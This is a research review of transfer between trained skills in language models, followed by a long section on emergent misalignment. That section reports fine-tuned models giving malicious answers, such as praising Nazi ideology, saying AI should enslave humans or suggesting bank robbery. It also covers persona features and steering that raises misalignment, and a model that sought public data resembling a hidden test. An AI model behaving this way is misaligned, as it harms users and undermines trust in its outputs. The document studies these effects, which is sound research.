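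The methods that best resist retraining are all blacklists, which remove only the abilities someone chose to list. They produce a general model with a gap in its knowledge, which may be enough to keep a public chatbot from helping with a weapon. A Python specialist in Casper's sense would have to lose law, cooking, persuasion and every other ability that programming does not need, including those nobody thought to list. The parity networks came closest to this, but they had only two families of skills to separate.

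## Does training on one kind of problem improve performance on others?

Removing biology from a model also weakens it in related subjects, so training a model on one subject might strengthen it in others. This would help developers a lot, because some subjects are much easier to train on than others. A computer can check millions of answers in mathematics and programming and reward the right ones, but it cannot reliably check a business plan or a letter of condolence. Developers who train a model on mathematics therefore hope it will get better at reasoning in general.

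*Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites research in cognitive neuroscience suggesting that learning mathematics improves people's reasoning in other areas. For language models, whether training on one kind of problem helps with others depends heavily on the training method.

### A survey of reasoning models

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 publicly available models trained to reason, using twelve tests in three groups. Four tests covered mathematics, and four covered other kinds of reasoning: graduate-level science, programming, planning, and exams for healthcare specialists. The last four, which the researchers call non-reasoning tasks, covered conversation about a passage, common sense about time, following precise instructions, and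 spotting invented facts.

To measure transfer, they first calculated each model's relative gain on each test, compared with the version from before the reasoning training:

relative gain = (score after − score before) / score before.

They then averaged the gains within each group and defined the Transferability Index (TI) as

TI = 100% × (average gain in the other group) / (average gain in mathematics).

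For example, if a model's scores rose by 60% in mathematics and 30% in other reasoning, its index for other reasoning is 50%. A negative index means the model improved at mathematics and got worse at the other tasks.

The main comparison covers nine models trained to imitate worked solutions and six trained with reinforcement learning (RL). All nine imitation models had a negative index on non-reasoning tasks, while five of the six RL models had a positive one. On other reasoning tasks, 14 of the 15 models had a positive index. The claim in the paper's abstract that most models good at mathematics fail to transfer their gains is therefore true only of non-reasoning tasks.

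The RL and imitation models also had different starting points. All six RL models began as base models, which have had no training in following instructions. Seven of the nine imitation models began as finished assistants, whose scores had further to fall. On the test of spotting invented facts, for instance, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 17.2 and the finished assistant scored 64.6. Part of RL's apparent advantage could therefore come from lower starting scores.

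### The same problems, taught in two ways

Huan and colleagues removed this difference in a controlled experiment. They trained every version from the same base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, which has about 14 billion weights, on the same 47,000 mathematics problems.

To train the imitation versions, the researchers had a larger model write solutions and kept only those that reached the right answer. One version was trained on solutions with long passages of reasoning, and another on solutions without them. The RL version was given no worked solutions. It made 16 attempts at each problem, and the software rewarded those with the right final answer.

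The table gives the average score in each group of tests.

| Version | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Imitation, long reasoning | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Imitation, no long reasoning | 32.2 | 44.1 | 29.0 |
| RL | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints an average of 60.0 for the RL version on other reasoning, but the four scores it gives average 51.0.)

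The RL version improved on all twelve tests, though it was trained only on mathematics. Imitating long reasoning raised the mathematics scores almost as much but more than halved the average on non-reasoning tasks. It also lowered the programming score from 29.7 to 21.9, while RL raised it to 40.6.

### How one low score can drive the index

The Transferability Index makes these results look more precise than they are. For the RL version on non-reasoning tasks, the calculation is as follows.

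| Test | Before | After | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation about a passage (CoQA) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 182.0% |
| Common sense about time | 67.7 | 74.0 | 9.3% |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 1.2% |
| Spotting invented facts | 35.7 | 40.7 | 14.0% |

The average gain on non-reasoning tasks is 51.6%, compared with 175.9% in mathematics, so the index is 51.6 / 175.9, or about 29%. Most of the non-reasoning gain comes from CoQA, where the base model scored only 10, so any improvement looks large in relative terms. Without CoQA, the average gain is 8.2% and the index falls to about 5%, so transfer to non-reasoning tasks is still positive but much weaker.

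The planning test has the same effect on the index for other reasoning. The base model scored 10.7 on the planning test, and all three trained versions scored between 65 and 70. Applying the paper's formula to its printed scores gives an index of about 84% for RL and 86% for imitating long reasoning, although the paper reports 79.6% and 68.6%. Without the planning test, the index is about 15% for RL and slightly below zero for imitation. So RL did transfer better to the other three tests, but the full index doesn't show this.

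The planning questions were multiple-choice, and the base model's score of 10.7 is lower than guessing would earn on most multiple-choice tests. The model probably often failed to answer in the required form. If so, much of its later improvement came from learning to do that, which is useful but has little to do with mathematics.

Raw scores are a better guide than the index, partly because a small gain in mathematics can inflate it. The version that imitated solutions without long reasoning improved least at mathematics, yet its index for other reasoning is 741.5%. In the survey, a model with 1.5 billion parameters has the highest index for non-reasoning tasks, 104.5%. Its score rose from 0.3 to 1.3 on CoQA and from 1.1 to 2.1 on spotting invented facts, and fell slightly on the other two tests.

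### Lost abilities or changed habits?

The imitation versions did so badly on some tests that lack of knowledge cannot be the whole explanation. The version trained to imitate long reasoning scored 2.3 on spotting invented facts, a test of judging whether statements are accurate. Guessing in the right format would score about 50.

Huan and colleagues also tested Qwen3-14B, the finished assistant that Qwen's developers built from the same base model, which lets users switch long reasoning on or off. Switching it on lowered the model's score from 70.7 to 5.5 on spotting invented facts and from 90.5 to 42.9 on following instructions. The weights were the same in both cases, so the model had not lost the knowledge. Long reasoning probably led it to answer in a form that the tests did not accept, or to not follow the instructions.

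Some of the damage from imitation may therefore be a change in behaviour rather than a loss of capability. Long reasoning cannot explain all of the damage, because the version that learned from solutions without long reasoning also scored only 3.3 on spotting invented facts. The tests do not show how much ability either version had lost. A developer could find out by giving each version a few examples in the required format, or a little retraining, and seeing how quickly the scores recovered.

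### Why RL might do less damage

Huan and colleagues attribute the difference to the source of the training text. Imitation trains a model to reproduce text that another model wrote. This training changes the model most where it would have written something different, even if only the style differs, so it learns to write "Hmm" and "Wait" as well as to solve equations.

In RL, the model learns from its own answers. The method in this experiment, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), gives each attempt a relative score:

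A = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards,

where the average and standard deviation cover all 16 attempts at the problem. If four attempts are right, each of them gets about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update makes attempts with positive scores more likely and attempts with negative scores less likely. If every attempt fails, they all get 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. RL therefore mostly changes how often a model does things it could already do, and gives it less reason to change its way of writing about other subjects.

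To test this explanation, the researchers measured how far each version's predictions had moved from the base model's. One of their measures was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a single position in a text is

KL = Σ p(new) × ln(p(new) / p(old)),

where Σ adds up the results for every possible next token. Suppose the base model gives two tokens a probability of 50% each. If training changes this to 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.02. A change to 70% and 30% gives 0.08, and a change to 90% and 10% gives 0.37.

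On mathematics problems, the divergence was 0.084 for the RL version and 0.372 for the version trained to imitate solutions without long reasoning. On the instruction-following test, it was 0.019 for RL and 0.283 for imitation. So RL on mathematics hardly changed the model's predictions on a task unlike mathematics, while imitation changed them substantially.

In one example, the prompt asked for a resignation email with a title in double angle brackets. The RL version wrote an ordinary email, and only 14 of its tokens had a different rank in the base model's list of likely next tokens. The version trained to imitate long reasoning began to discuss what the user wanted, then repeated itself for more than 3,000 tokens, and 158 tokens in its answer had changed rank.

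Huan and colleagues' measurements of the models' internal activity give reason to be cautious about this explanation. On non-reasoning tasks, internal activity changed almost as much with RL (36.9) as with imitating long reasoning (38.2), yet the average scores were 53.2 for RL and 21.1 for imitation. Internal change of this kind therefore does not predict how much performance a model loses.

The learning rate was also 50 times higher for imitation (5 × 10⁻⁵) than for RL (10⁻⁶). Developers often choose lower rates for RL, so the comparison may be realistic, but imitation at a lower rate might have done less damage. On the other hand, the RL model's predictions stayed close to those of the original model even though the researchers had switched off the penalty often used to keep them close.

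### Five ways of training on mathematics

Zhou and colleagues, also in July 2025, compared more methods but tested only reasoning. They used existing models where training would have been expensive, and trained two of their own. In most cases they also trained the models on general conversation data, as a developer would before release, and compared each with a similar model that had no special mathematics training.

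After continued pretraining on mathematical text, DeepSeekMath beat its counterpart on six of eight general reasoning tests, including science and commonsense questions. But Rho-Math, which had similar training on a different selection of text, improved on four and got worse on the other four. Training models to imitate answers to about 10 million mathematics, science and engineering questions gave similarly mixed results.

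Training models to imitate short solutions to mathematics problems gave the worst results. Zhou and colleagues trained two models this way, and their scores on school mathematics rose from 40.7 to 72.4 and 67.9. On general reasoning, each model improved on two tests and declined on six, so the training had apparently made them slightly worse at most other kinds of problems.

Training on long reasoning gave a different result. Other researchers had made a model called LIMO by fine-tuning a finished assistant with 32 billion weights on just 817 mathematics problems with long, self-correcting solutions. Relative to its starting scores, its accuracy rose by 10.2% on graduate-level science questions and by 11.8% on logic questions. It also wrote longer answers outside mathematics. So few examples could hardly have taught it much mathematics or science. They more likely encouraged it to use reasoning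 abilities it already had.

Huan and colleagues also tested LIMO, and their results mostly agree with Zhou and colleagues', despite the apparent conflict with their findings on imitation. In their tests, LIMO improved at science, programming and planning, and got slightly worse on all four non-reasoning tasks. Zhou and colleagues did not test such tasks, so they would not have seen this decline. The size of the gain is less certain. Huan and colleagues report a rise from 40.4 to 62.3 on a set of graduate-level science questions, or about 54%, compared with Zhou and colleagues' 10.2%. Differences in the questions and in the answer length allowed may explain some of this gap.

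Zhou and colleagues also found that RL on mathematics improved general reasoning in models that started from a version of Qwen already specialised in mathematics. Their results and the controlled experiment both favour RL, but all these models are small or old by current standards. The gains might be smaller in a leading model that already reasons well in every subject, because it would have less unused ability to bring out.

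### Does training on more subjects help?

If RL on mathematics alone can improve other abilities, RL on several subjects might improve them more. Huan and colleagues' survey includes one model trained on several subjects, General-Reasoner. Its developers trained the same Qwen3-14B-Base on 232,000 questions in subjects including mathematics, chemistry and business.

| RL version | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning |
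|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |
| Several subjects (General-Reasoner) | 40.0 | 52.0 | 45.9 |

The model trained on more subjects had almost the same average as the narrower one on other reasoning tasks. Its average on non-reasoning tasks was lower, and about the same as the base model's. Different teams trained the two models with different recipes, so the range of subjects may not have caused the difference. Still, training on more subjects did not automatically increase transfer.

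The training method seems to have mattered more than the breadth of the data. When Huan and colleagues trained the same base model to imitate solutions to General-Reasoner's broad set of questions, its average on non-reasoning tasks fell to 23.3. Zhou and colleagues also tried imitation on three public datasets that covered more than mathematics, including programming and logic, and none of them improved reasoning across a wide range of tasks.

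This differs from specialised pretraining, where general text in the training data protects a model's other abilities. General-Reasoner's questions covered many subjects, but the solutions used for imitation all came from one teacher and probably shared its style. A model can learn such a style even when the dataset covers many subjects.

### From checkable problems to open-ended ones

The tests discussed so far all have answers that a program can mark, but much valuable work doesn't, including most decisions about what to research. Researchers call the ability to make these decisions well "research taste", and several recent studies have tried to measure it.

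*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well a model can choose experiments and learn from the results on eight AI research problems, such as selecting training data or modelling human preferences. The tested model only described the experiments. A second model, the same in every run, wrote the code, so that programming skill would not affect the results much. Each attempt could use one graphics processor for up to 40 hours.

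The researchers recruited 24 human experts, gave them the same conditions and took the best attempt on each task as the standard. They then calculated

compute multiplier = processor time the expert needed / processor time the model needed,

with both times measured to the same score. If an expert took 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the multiplier is 2. The overall figure is a geometric mean, so multipliers of 0.5 and 8 on two tasks would give √(0.5 × 8) = 2.

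Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The interval is wide because results varied greatly between tasks. Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the final result has improved more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months on the paper's scale.

This is an impressive result on work that people long thought required expert judgement. But Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks whose results were easy to check. In most runs the model could get a score for each attempt, usually within ten minutes, and use it to choose the next experiment.

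They tested how much this helped by hiding the scoring rule in four of the tasks. The multiplier of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, but with only four tasks, the drop was not statistically significant. The human standard also came from experts who could see their scores, so the lower figure does not show that the model would lose to people working under the same conditions. The models partly compensated by building their own tests, and Opus 5.0 often looked for public data similar to what it expected in the hidden test.

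Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions and found no component that was new to the research literature. They found none in the human experts' submissions either, so these tasks may not have required original ideas. The clearest human advantage was in judging whether a result was real. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied by chance and later ignored improvements smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

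### Choosing what to work on

Deciding which problem deserves an experiment is harder to score, because the result may take years to appear. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a separate test from *TasteVal*, uses the opinions of experienced researchers instead. A model reads two proposals for AI safety research and chooses which is better, and its score is the share of choices that match the researchers' preferences.

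The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would match them on 77%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near 50%, about the score from guessing, though both were among the best on general tests of AI agents. If skill at checkable work carried over fully to this kind of judgement, these models should have done much better.

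With 92 pairs, however, the standard error of a score near 50% is about

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) = 0.052,

or five percentage points. Even 60% is less than two standard errors above guessing, and small differences between models mean little. Fable 5 also did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answered the same question, models paid too much attention to how closely each one answered it.

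The human judgments used as the standard are uncertain too. Before discussing the proposals, researchers agreed only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues had them discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores, then kept only the preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence. This raised agreement to 68%. Keeping only pairs of proposals with a clear difference in score raised it to 77%.

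In the comments on *TASTE*, a reader objected that the human researchers could discuss their judgements and the models could not. Someone agreed in reply, but argued for varying how long the models reason instead. The objection weakens the comparison between people and models, but it does not explain why models that lead on other tests do so badly on this one. The models might have good reasons to disagree with the researchers, but nobody has yet carried out the proposals to check.

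Two other studies separate the choice of a direction from the details of a project, but they differ on where models fall short. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 in four areas of computer science and compared more than 90,000 resulting proposals with the papers published in 2026. The models were reasonably good at finding the broad directions a field would take, but much worse at turning them into the concrete approaches that researchers went on to use. This comparison is a limited measure of quality, since a good idea that nobody published would count against the model.

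Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found nearly the reverse in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. The standards differ, since matching what a whole field does next is a different test from improving on one scholar's papers. Their result fits better with *TasteVal*, where models did well once someone else had chosen the problem.

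A test at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also suggests that high scores on standard tests do not guarantee good results in practical work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports results for six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its general index of capabilities. Models therefore seem weaker at open-ended work than at checkable work, but there are still too few tests to establish how large the gap is or whether it is growing.

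A gap also does not mean that nothing transfers. Fable 5 might have scored lower on *TASTE* without its training on checkable problems, or higher if that training had not taught it to focus so closely on the question. To find out, researchers would have to test the same model on open-ended work before and after such training, as Huan and colleagues did with mathematics. They would also need to test its answers in more than one format, so that they did not mistake a change in habits for a change in judgement.

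## Why can training on one bad behaviour change a model everywhere?

Imitating another model's mathematics solutions changed how some models answered questions unrelated to mathematics. Emergent misalignment is a more worrying change of this kind, because it can affect how a model treats its users on almost any subject. Betley, Warncke and colleagues named the effect. In the best-known case, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also began to give malicious answers to ordinary questions (*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, 2026).

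### The insecure-code experiment

In each of the 6,000 training examples, a user asks for help with a program, and the assistant replies with code that has a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code before this training. Afterward, it did so on more than 80% of similar tasks it had not seen.

The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. Some answers gave harmful or illegal advice, praised Nazi ideology or said that AI should enslave humans. To measure how often this happened, they sampled many answers to eight open-ended questions. A second language model scored each answer for harm and coherence, and the researchers left out the incoherent ones. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0% of the time before the training and 20% after it. The newer GPT-4.1 gave them about 50% of the time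 after training, while weaker models gave hardly any.

The fine-tuned GPT-4o also did worse on tests of truthfulness and of ethical choices in social situations. Its abilities had not noticeably declined, according to the replies to reviewers in the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published with the paper. So the training mainly changed the model's behaviour, and did so unevenly, since most of its answers were still harmless.

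### What the controls rule out

Betley and colleagues trained three kinds of comparison model. The first learned from the same coding requests, but with secure code as the answers. It did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code, or on answers without explanations, was not enough to cause the misalignment.

Another comparison model was trained to comply with harmful requests, which is known as jailbreak training. It complied, but it did not show the same broad misalignment. The insecure-code model usually still refused openly harmful requests, yet it gave harmful answers to innocent ones. Emergent misalignment therefore involves more than losing the tendency to refuse.

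In the last comparison, the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for security flaws, for example for teaching. This model learned to write the same code, but it did not become broadly misaligned either. The cause of the broad misalignment must therefore depend on how the answer relates to the request. The same insecure code helps a user who asked for it but harms one who doesn't know the assistant added a flaw.

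### Numbers, formats and base models

Training on data other than code can also produce misaligned answers. Betley and colleagues instructed a language model to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then removed the instruction and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the resulting 14,927 sequences, which often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers. Sequences from a model with no special instruction, or with an instruction to be helpful, had almost no such effect.

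The models' misalignment depended heavily on the format of the question and answer. The number-trained model gave the most misaligned answers when a question appeared inside text resembling its training examples. GPT-4o trained on insecure code became more misaligned when it had to answer in JSON, a data format, or in Python code. The Python format also brought out misalignment in models that had seemed unaffected.

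One popular theory was that emergent misalignment depends on the later training that teaches a model to be safe, perhaps because this training also gives the model a clear idea of unsafe behaviour. Researchers tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a base model without safety training, on either insecure or secure code. The model answered every question with code, so they embedded the questions in a small web program. The insecure-code version gave many more misaligned answers than the secure-code version, so safety training is not necessary for the effect.

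It also gave more misaligned answers than a safety-trained version of the same model, but that comparison is less reliable because some outputs contained both insecure code and hostile messages, which made it hard to separate the trained behaviour from its spread. The researchers tightened their filter, checked the remaining answers by hand, and found that most contained something misaligned besides the insecure code.

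### Does the model infer an intention?

Betley and colleagues' hypothesis is that the assistant's apparent intention in the examples matters, as well as their content. We can state the idea as a problem of inference. Suppose the examples are evidence about what kind of character the assistant is. By Bayes' rule,

P(character | examples) ∝ P(character) × P(examples | character).

A helpful assistant is very unlikely to write secretly flawed code. A character who is malicious in general would explain such code about as well as one who sabotages Python programs but is otherwise kind and honest. The examples therefore leave the relative probability of these two characters unchanged. If the generally malicious character were 50 times as common as the other in the text the model learned from, it would still be 50 times as probable after 6,000 examples.

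The same rule explains the result of the control in which the user asks for the flaws. A helpful assistant would also produce those examples, and it was already by far the most probable character, so nothing needs to change.

Owain Evans, a co-author of the paper, gives an informal version of this argument in an interview with Qureshi (2026). A person who is malicious only about code would be a strange character, with few examples in the pretraining text. But Evans adds that neural networks can learn very specific habits, and that nobody can fully explain why they do not do so here. Training adjusts weights in small steps and need not follow anything like Bayes' rule.

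A *Nature* referee suggested a simpler reading of the control. Mentioning a security class is a strong cue, and the model may have learned to write flawed code only when it sees such a cue. The authors replied that subtly wrong advice misaligns models slightly more than obviously wrong advice, which would be surprising if the models were just reacting to suspicious wording. This is better evidence against a reaction to wording than against the referee's explanation, because a model could use the user's request as a cue without representing anybody's intention.

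A later experiment makes the inference account more plausible. Evans and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless facts about a person's tastes and life, such as a favourite composer. Together, the facts fitted Adolf Hitler. The model began to call itself Hitler and express his political views, although the training data contained no politics. No single fact identified Hitler, so the model must have combined the clues with what it knew from pretraining.

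### The persona inside the model

If a model takes on a character, the network should contain some trace of it. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for one in GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They first showed that training the model on incorrect advice about any one of eight subjects, including health, car maintenance and mathematics, made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct advice did not. After training on bad car advice, for instance, the model suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

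At each layer, a language model represents a token as a long list of numbers, called its activation. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few simpler parts:

h ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + b,

where h is the activation, each v is a fixed direction called a feature, each a shows how active that feature is, and b is a constant. Only a few of the 2.1 million features are active at any time, and people can often work out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most.

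Wang and colleagues measured which features became more active after training on bad advice and chose the 1,000 with the largest increases. They then tested whether each feature affected behaviour by "steering", which means adding a multiple of its direction to the activations:

h(new) = h + s × v.

A positive s strengthens the feature and a negative s weakens it. Ten features stood out because strengthening them made the original GPT-4o misaligned and weakening them made the fine-tuned versions less misaligned.

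The most powerful feature, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" feature, responded strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, including war criminals and fictional villains. Several other features responded to sarcasm, especially sarcastic bad advice. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that weakening the toxic persona feature almost completely suppressed misalignment after insecure-code training, but not after training on bad legal information. Steering is also crude and sometimes made the answers incoherent.

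One explanation is that the model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, including bad ones. Fine-tuning on flawed code or wrong advice then strengthens a bad character, because doing so makes those outputs more probable and lowers the loss. That character also has its own ways of talking about money, politics and people, so the model's answers on those subjects change too.

Reinforcement learning gave similar results. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, for incorrect answers in a narrow field. The reward was only a score, so the model had no malicious text to copy, but it still became broadly misaligned. Its reasoning sometimes described it as having a "bad boy persona". The misalignment was stronger in a version without safety training.

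Only some of the training data has to be bad. In mixtures of good and bad examples, mild misalignment appeared when 75% of the code was insecure, or when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong. The toxic persona feature became more active with as little as 5% bad data, a level at which the researchers' test questions produced no misaligned answers.

Later studies extend this evidence to other models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small set of directions in a model's activations that existed before fine-tuning and were common to four unrelated kinds of bad data. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut the misalignment rate from 27.7% to 0%. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised its rate to as much as 45.4%. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues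 (2026) found features with similar effects in four open models. They searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories of villains and domination.

### Why one evil character is too simple

Wang and colleagues found that different training data led to different kinds of bad behaviour, so the evidence for persona features does not mean that the model has simply switched to a single evil character. Models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control or violated privacy, while those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors.

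Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, go further and reject the idea of a general evil persona. For each test question, they measured how far its activation in the original model was from the average activation of the training questions:

distance = 1 − cos(angle between the two activations).

The smaller this distance, the more malicious the answers were after fine-tuning. Across 12 combinations of models and training data, the correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73. Distance would probably predict malice less well for any single question, because the researchers averaged scores over groups of up to 20 questions and used the layer where the relation was strongest.

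They then compared four models trained on insecure code with the original models instructed to be evil. They argue that if fine-tuning simply gave the models an evil character, the two groups should show the same pattern.

| Model | Correlation after insecure-code training | Correlation with an instruction to be evil |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.856 | −0.079 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.644 | −0.280 |
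| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.645 | −0.663 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.836 | +0.693 |

After fine-tuning, malice always decreased with distance, while the instruction had no consistent effect. But in Olmo the two correlations were almost identical, which can't be seen from the paper's average of −0.082 for the instruction. An instruction is also present in every conversation, so we would expect its influence to depend less on the topic.

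The internal directions also differed. In Olmo, the misalignment directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were very similar (0.77, where 1 means identical), but those for medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical-advice direction from the medical model lowered its misalignment rate from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code direction instead raised it to 15.28%.

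Li and colleagues' results are strong evidence against a single internal switch that every kind of bad data turns on. They are compatible with a looser version of the persona account, in which a model has several bad characters available and each becomes more likely in conversations that resemble the training data. The *Nature* paper's response to referees gives a similar picture as an intuition, in which many characters may be active at once and random sampling determines which one answers.

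### Does misalignment come with the skill?

Betley and colleagues tested versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct every ten training steps to see whether models learn their narrow task before becoming misaligned or whether the two develop together. Models trained on secure and insecure code first began to differ in the kind of code they wrote, then in alignment after about 40 steps. But the models trained on insecure code kept getting better at their task as their misalignment grew, so the researchers doubted that stopping training early would be a simple solution.

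Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reached a more hopeful conclusion with other models. In seven training runs that produced misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93% of the insecure-code task by the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, that checkpoint was step 8 of about 40. But the researchers treated misalignment as absent if they found no statistically significant difference from a model trained on secure code, and a test of 720 answers could have missed a small difference. The two studies also used different models, so the timing may really differ.

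In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to give risky financial advice, using 29 different learning schedules. A learning schedule determines how the size of the training steps changes over time. Some schedules reduced the steps smoothly, and others made them rise and fall repeatedly. The researchers hoped that one schedule would produce a model that gave risky financial advice but behaved well elsewhere.

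To search for such a solution, they compared pairs of runs and calculated

largest gap = max [alignment(A) − alignment(B)], for all pairs where loss(A) < loss(B).

A large gap would mean that run A had learned the financial task better than run B and also stayed better aligned. The gaps were small and shrank with more test questions, so they were probably mostly noise. No schedule taught the model the task without also affecting the rest of its behaviour. In most of the other combinations of models and data that Zhang and colleagues tried, lower training loss also went with more misalignment.

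This makes it less likely that badly chosen settings cause emergent misalignment. But all 29 schedules used the same model, dataset and training objective, so they don't rule out a narrow solution. Earlier work cited in the paper found that the broad solution is easier to reach through training than the narrow one, and more stable. Changing the data or the objective might still lead to the narrow solution.

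### How broad is "broad"?

Much of the disagreement about emergent misalignment concerns the size and reach of the effect. The 20% figure came from eight questions that the researchers had selected as interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that GPT-4o's rate was only about 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The most critical *Nature* referee noted that models other than GPT-4o scored about 3% or less on those questions. The researchers replied that GPT-4.1 scored much higher, and that the existence of the effect mattered more than its exact rate. They argued that a model that tells a user to commit suicide is a serious problem even if it does so only a few per cent of the time.

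That is a fair reply about safety, but low rates make the cause harder to establish. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, rescored one set of answers in several ways, and the share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge and on how they treated borderline scores. They also fine-tuned a small model on odd but harmless material, such as unpopular tastes in art and music, and 5.88% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. Zhang and colleagues found some broad misalignment after training on the most popular human answers to chemistry questions, though the least popular answers caused more. A rate of 5% therefore means little without a good control. The difference between 20% and 0% in GPT-4o is much harder to explain this way, particularly as training on secure code did not produce it.

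The same referee argued that the effect should have been expected. Earlier research had found a single internal direction that controls whether a model refuses a request, so training on a narrow dataset could weaken refusals everywhere. The authors replied that refusals protect against malicious users, whereas their model gave malicious answers to harmless users, and that the jailbreak control had separated the two. The referee was right that refusals can weaken across subjects. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) trained models to stop refusing in one area, such as cybersecurity, and the models then refused less in other areas too, especially those with similar internal representations. But the insecure-code model mostly kept its refusals, so weaker refusals cannot be the whole explanation.

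In one set of experiments, training on bad medical, financial or sports advice raised misalignment rates to as much as 40%, but critics on an AI safety forum questioned calling this misalignment "broad". Both the training examples and the test questions were requests for advice in plain English. One critic considered this a short step, and pointed out that the longer step from code to advice had produced much weaker effects in open models. One of the researchers replied that "domain" meant subject matter, and that going from recommending the wrong vitamin to suggesting a pyramid scheme was a considerable change. Both agreed that the dispute was partly about definitions. The critic thought that misalignment spreads like any other concept, in proportion to how similar a new situation is to the training data, and so deserves no special name.

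Later evidence supports the critic's point about similarity. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment rates fell by about half on average. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) finds that the kind of task matters more than the subject. A model trained to be a bad tutor in one subject tended to be a bad tutor in others, but misalignment fell sharply when the task changed, even if the subject was similar.

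Similarity does not account for all of it, though. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They used 3,202 test items and left out those on the same subject as the training data. For each behaviour they calculated

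shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

For example, if a model deceived in 50% of its answers before training and 75% afterwards, the shift would be 0.5, because the rate rose by 25 of a possible 50 percentage points. Six of the eight models had average shifts between about 0.2 and 0.57, while models trained on good answers to the same questions had shifts near zero. Ministral-3-14B had the largest shift, but some of it may reflect a loss of ability, since the model's scores on ordinary tests also fell by nearly seven points.

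The usual eight questions missed some of these changes. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to those questions but shifted discrimination by 0.18. Fine-tuned models with identical rates of misaligned answers to the eight questions often differed considerably in how they misbehaved. The effect therefore reaches many subjects and kinds of conduct, but it doesn't make the model equally bad in all of them.

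### Newer and larger models

It is unclear whether stronger models are more vulnerable. Betley and colleagues found more misalignment in stronger OpenAI models. In Schreiber and Goldstein's study of 12 open models, the only two that became misaligned in both training runs had 235 billion and 671 billion weights. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation with size, but their largest model had only 70 billion weights. Their test may also have picked up smaller effects, since it covered more kinds of data and behaviour.

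The two newest models in Domingues and colleagues' study changed the least, with average shifts of 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B and 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B. This may not mean that newer models are safer. The researchers fine-tuned a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, and in Qwen3.8 these additions left unchanged much of the machinery that combines information from different tokens. Gemma 4 still had a shift of 0.425 in deception. By contrast, *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that insecure-code training made Qwen3.5, a recent model with 397 billion weights, less aligned.

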